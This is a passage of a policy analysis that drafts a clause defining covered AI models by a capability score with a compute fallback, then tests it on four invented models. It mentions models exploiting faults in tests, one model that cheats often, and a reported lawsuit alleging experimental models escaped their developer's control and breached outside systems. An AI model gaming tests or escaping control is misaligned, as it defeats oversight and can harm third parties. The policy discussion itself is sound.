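> 2. *Edition.* "Score" means a number that the Agency calculates with the formula, benchmarks and data in Schedule 1. Schedule 1 reproduces the Epoch Capabilities Index as it stood on 1 December 2026. Later changes by Epoch AI do not alter Schedule 1.
>
> 3. *Anchors.* The scale is set so that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scores 150, using the results for both in Schedule 1.
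>
> 4. *Elicitation.* The tester shall test the most capable version that the developer uses or offers, without safeguards that make it refuse tasks. The tester shall double the computing budget until a further doubling adds less than one point. If the model exploits a fault in a test, the tester shall repair the fault and repeat the run.
>
> 5. *Tester.* A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations shall notify the Agency within 14 days of first using it for any purpose except testing. The Agency shall then choose a tester that has no financial interest in any AI developer. The Agency may also order a test of any other model.
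>
> 6. *Uncertainty.* The Agency shall calculate the probability in paragraph 1 from at least twelve benchmark results between 10% and 90%. The tester shall produce at least eight of these results itself.
>
> 7. *Updates.* The Agency may replace Schedule 1 once a year, after 60 days' public notice. It shall first score at least five models near the threshold on both editions and move the threshold by the median difference between the two scores.
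>
> 8. *Fallback.* While a model has no score under this section, it is a covered model if the developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations.

The 20% in paragraph 1 is based on treating a missed model as four times as bad as a wrongly covered one. If the score's 90% interval extends three points either side of the estimate, the clause would apply from an estimate of about 158.5. A legislature that cared more about sparing harmless models could choose 50%, which would raise that starting point to 160.

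Paragraph 6 makes the score harder to lower. Reducing one of twelve equally weighted results from 50% to 30% would lower the overall score by about 0.7 points, compared with 2.1 points if there were only four results. Results from the developer can make up at most a third of the minimum number of results.

Paragraph 4 could be the most expensive to carry out, because some models keep improving with larger budgets and the tester might have to double the budget many times. The Agency would probably need a spending limit, and developers with models near the threshold would argue about where to set it. Repairing a fault and repeating the run avoids the choice that METR faced with GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model that cheats often could keep the tester busy for weeks. The fallback at least removes the developer's reason to want a delay, because a large model remains a covered model until the test is over.

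### Four models under the clause

| Invented model | Training operations | Score if tested | Before a test | After a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier model | 3 × 10^26 | 168 | Covered | Covered |
| Untested internal model | 2 × 10^26 | Unknown | Covered, but officials may not know | Depends on the score |
| Cheap model distilled from a frontier model | 4 × 10^24 | 155 | Exempt | Exempt |
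| Specialised biology model | 2 × 10^23 | None | Exempt | Exempt |

The clause works well for the new frontier model. The developer has to notify the Agency soon after starting to use the model, and the danger tests can start at once because training compute already makes it a covered model. Its later score of 168 does not change this. If fewer than twelve of the model's results were below 90% because it performed so well, it would have no valid score, and the fallback would still apply.

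The fallback applies to the untested internal model as soon as training passes 10^25 operations, but the Agency may not find out unless the developer tells it. Officials could check chip purchases and electricity use, or rely on embedded evaluators of the kind AB 1 would require. The phrase "first using it" is also vague when a company trains a model continuously and its staff try a new version every week. The clause would need to say how much further training produces a new model.

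The exception for testing in paragraph 5 leaves a more serious gap. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had failed to secure and monitor tests of its models that summer. According to Focal News, Attorney General Rob Bonta said that experimental versions had escaped the company's control and breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and other systems. OpenAI has since admitted to 79 more cases in which it lost control of a model or a model reached outside networks. Under the clause, a company could run tests like these without notifying anyone. Removing the exception would help, but a capability score cannot trigger a duty to secure the test that produces it, so planned compute has to trigger that duty instead.

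The clause handles the distilled model badly. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one's answers, which gives it much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. At 4 × 10^24 operations, this model is below the fallback, so nobody has to test it unless the Agency orders a test. Even if tested, a score of 155 with a margin of three points gives it less than a 1% chance of reaching 160. Yet it would be about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which can complete about half of cyberattack tasks that take an expert three hours, and cheap enough to run against thousands of targets.

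If the model scored 159, it would have about a 29% chance of being at 160 or higher, and the clause would apply to it after the test. This might be too late, because a developer that had already published the model's parameters couldn't withdraw them, whatever the danger tests found.

According to the Center for Data Innovation, New York's RAISE Act initially covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed this in favour of California's language. Legislators could add to paragraph 8 any model that a developer distils from its own covered model. The developer would know it had done this, and the Agency could check its training records. Covering models distilled from another developer's model would be harder, because outsiders can collect a model's answers through ordinary accounts and deny it. It would also cover many small, harmless models whose makers had used a few thousand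 answers from a chatbot.

The specialised biology model, which predicts mutations that help a virus evade immunity, isn't covered. The Agency could order a test but wouldn't get a score, because the model can't perform the tasks in the Schedule 1 benchmarks.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a separate compute threshold for such models. It required reports on any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the order's general threshold. That would have covered both the invented model and Evo 2, a model of DNA that the nonprofit Arc Institute released in 2025. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion units of DNA, which works out to about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or 22 times the threshold. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals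 and plants from the training data. A trigger based on dangerous pathogens in the training data would exempt Evo 2 as released, cover the invented model, and apply to anyone who later trained Evo 2 on the excluded viruses.
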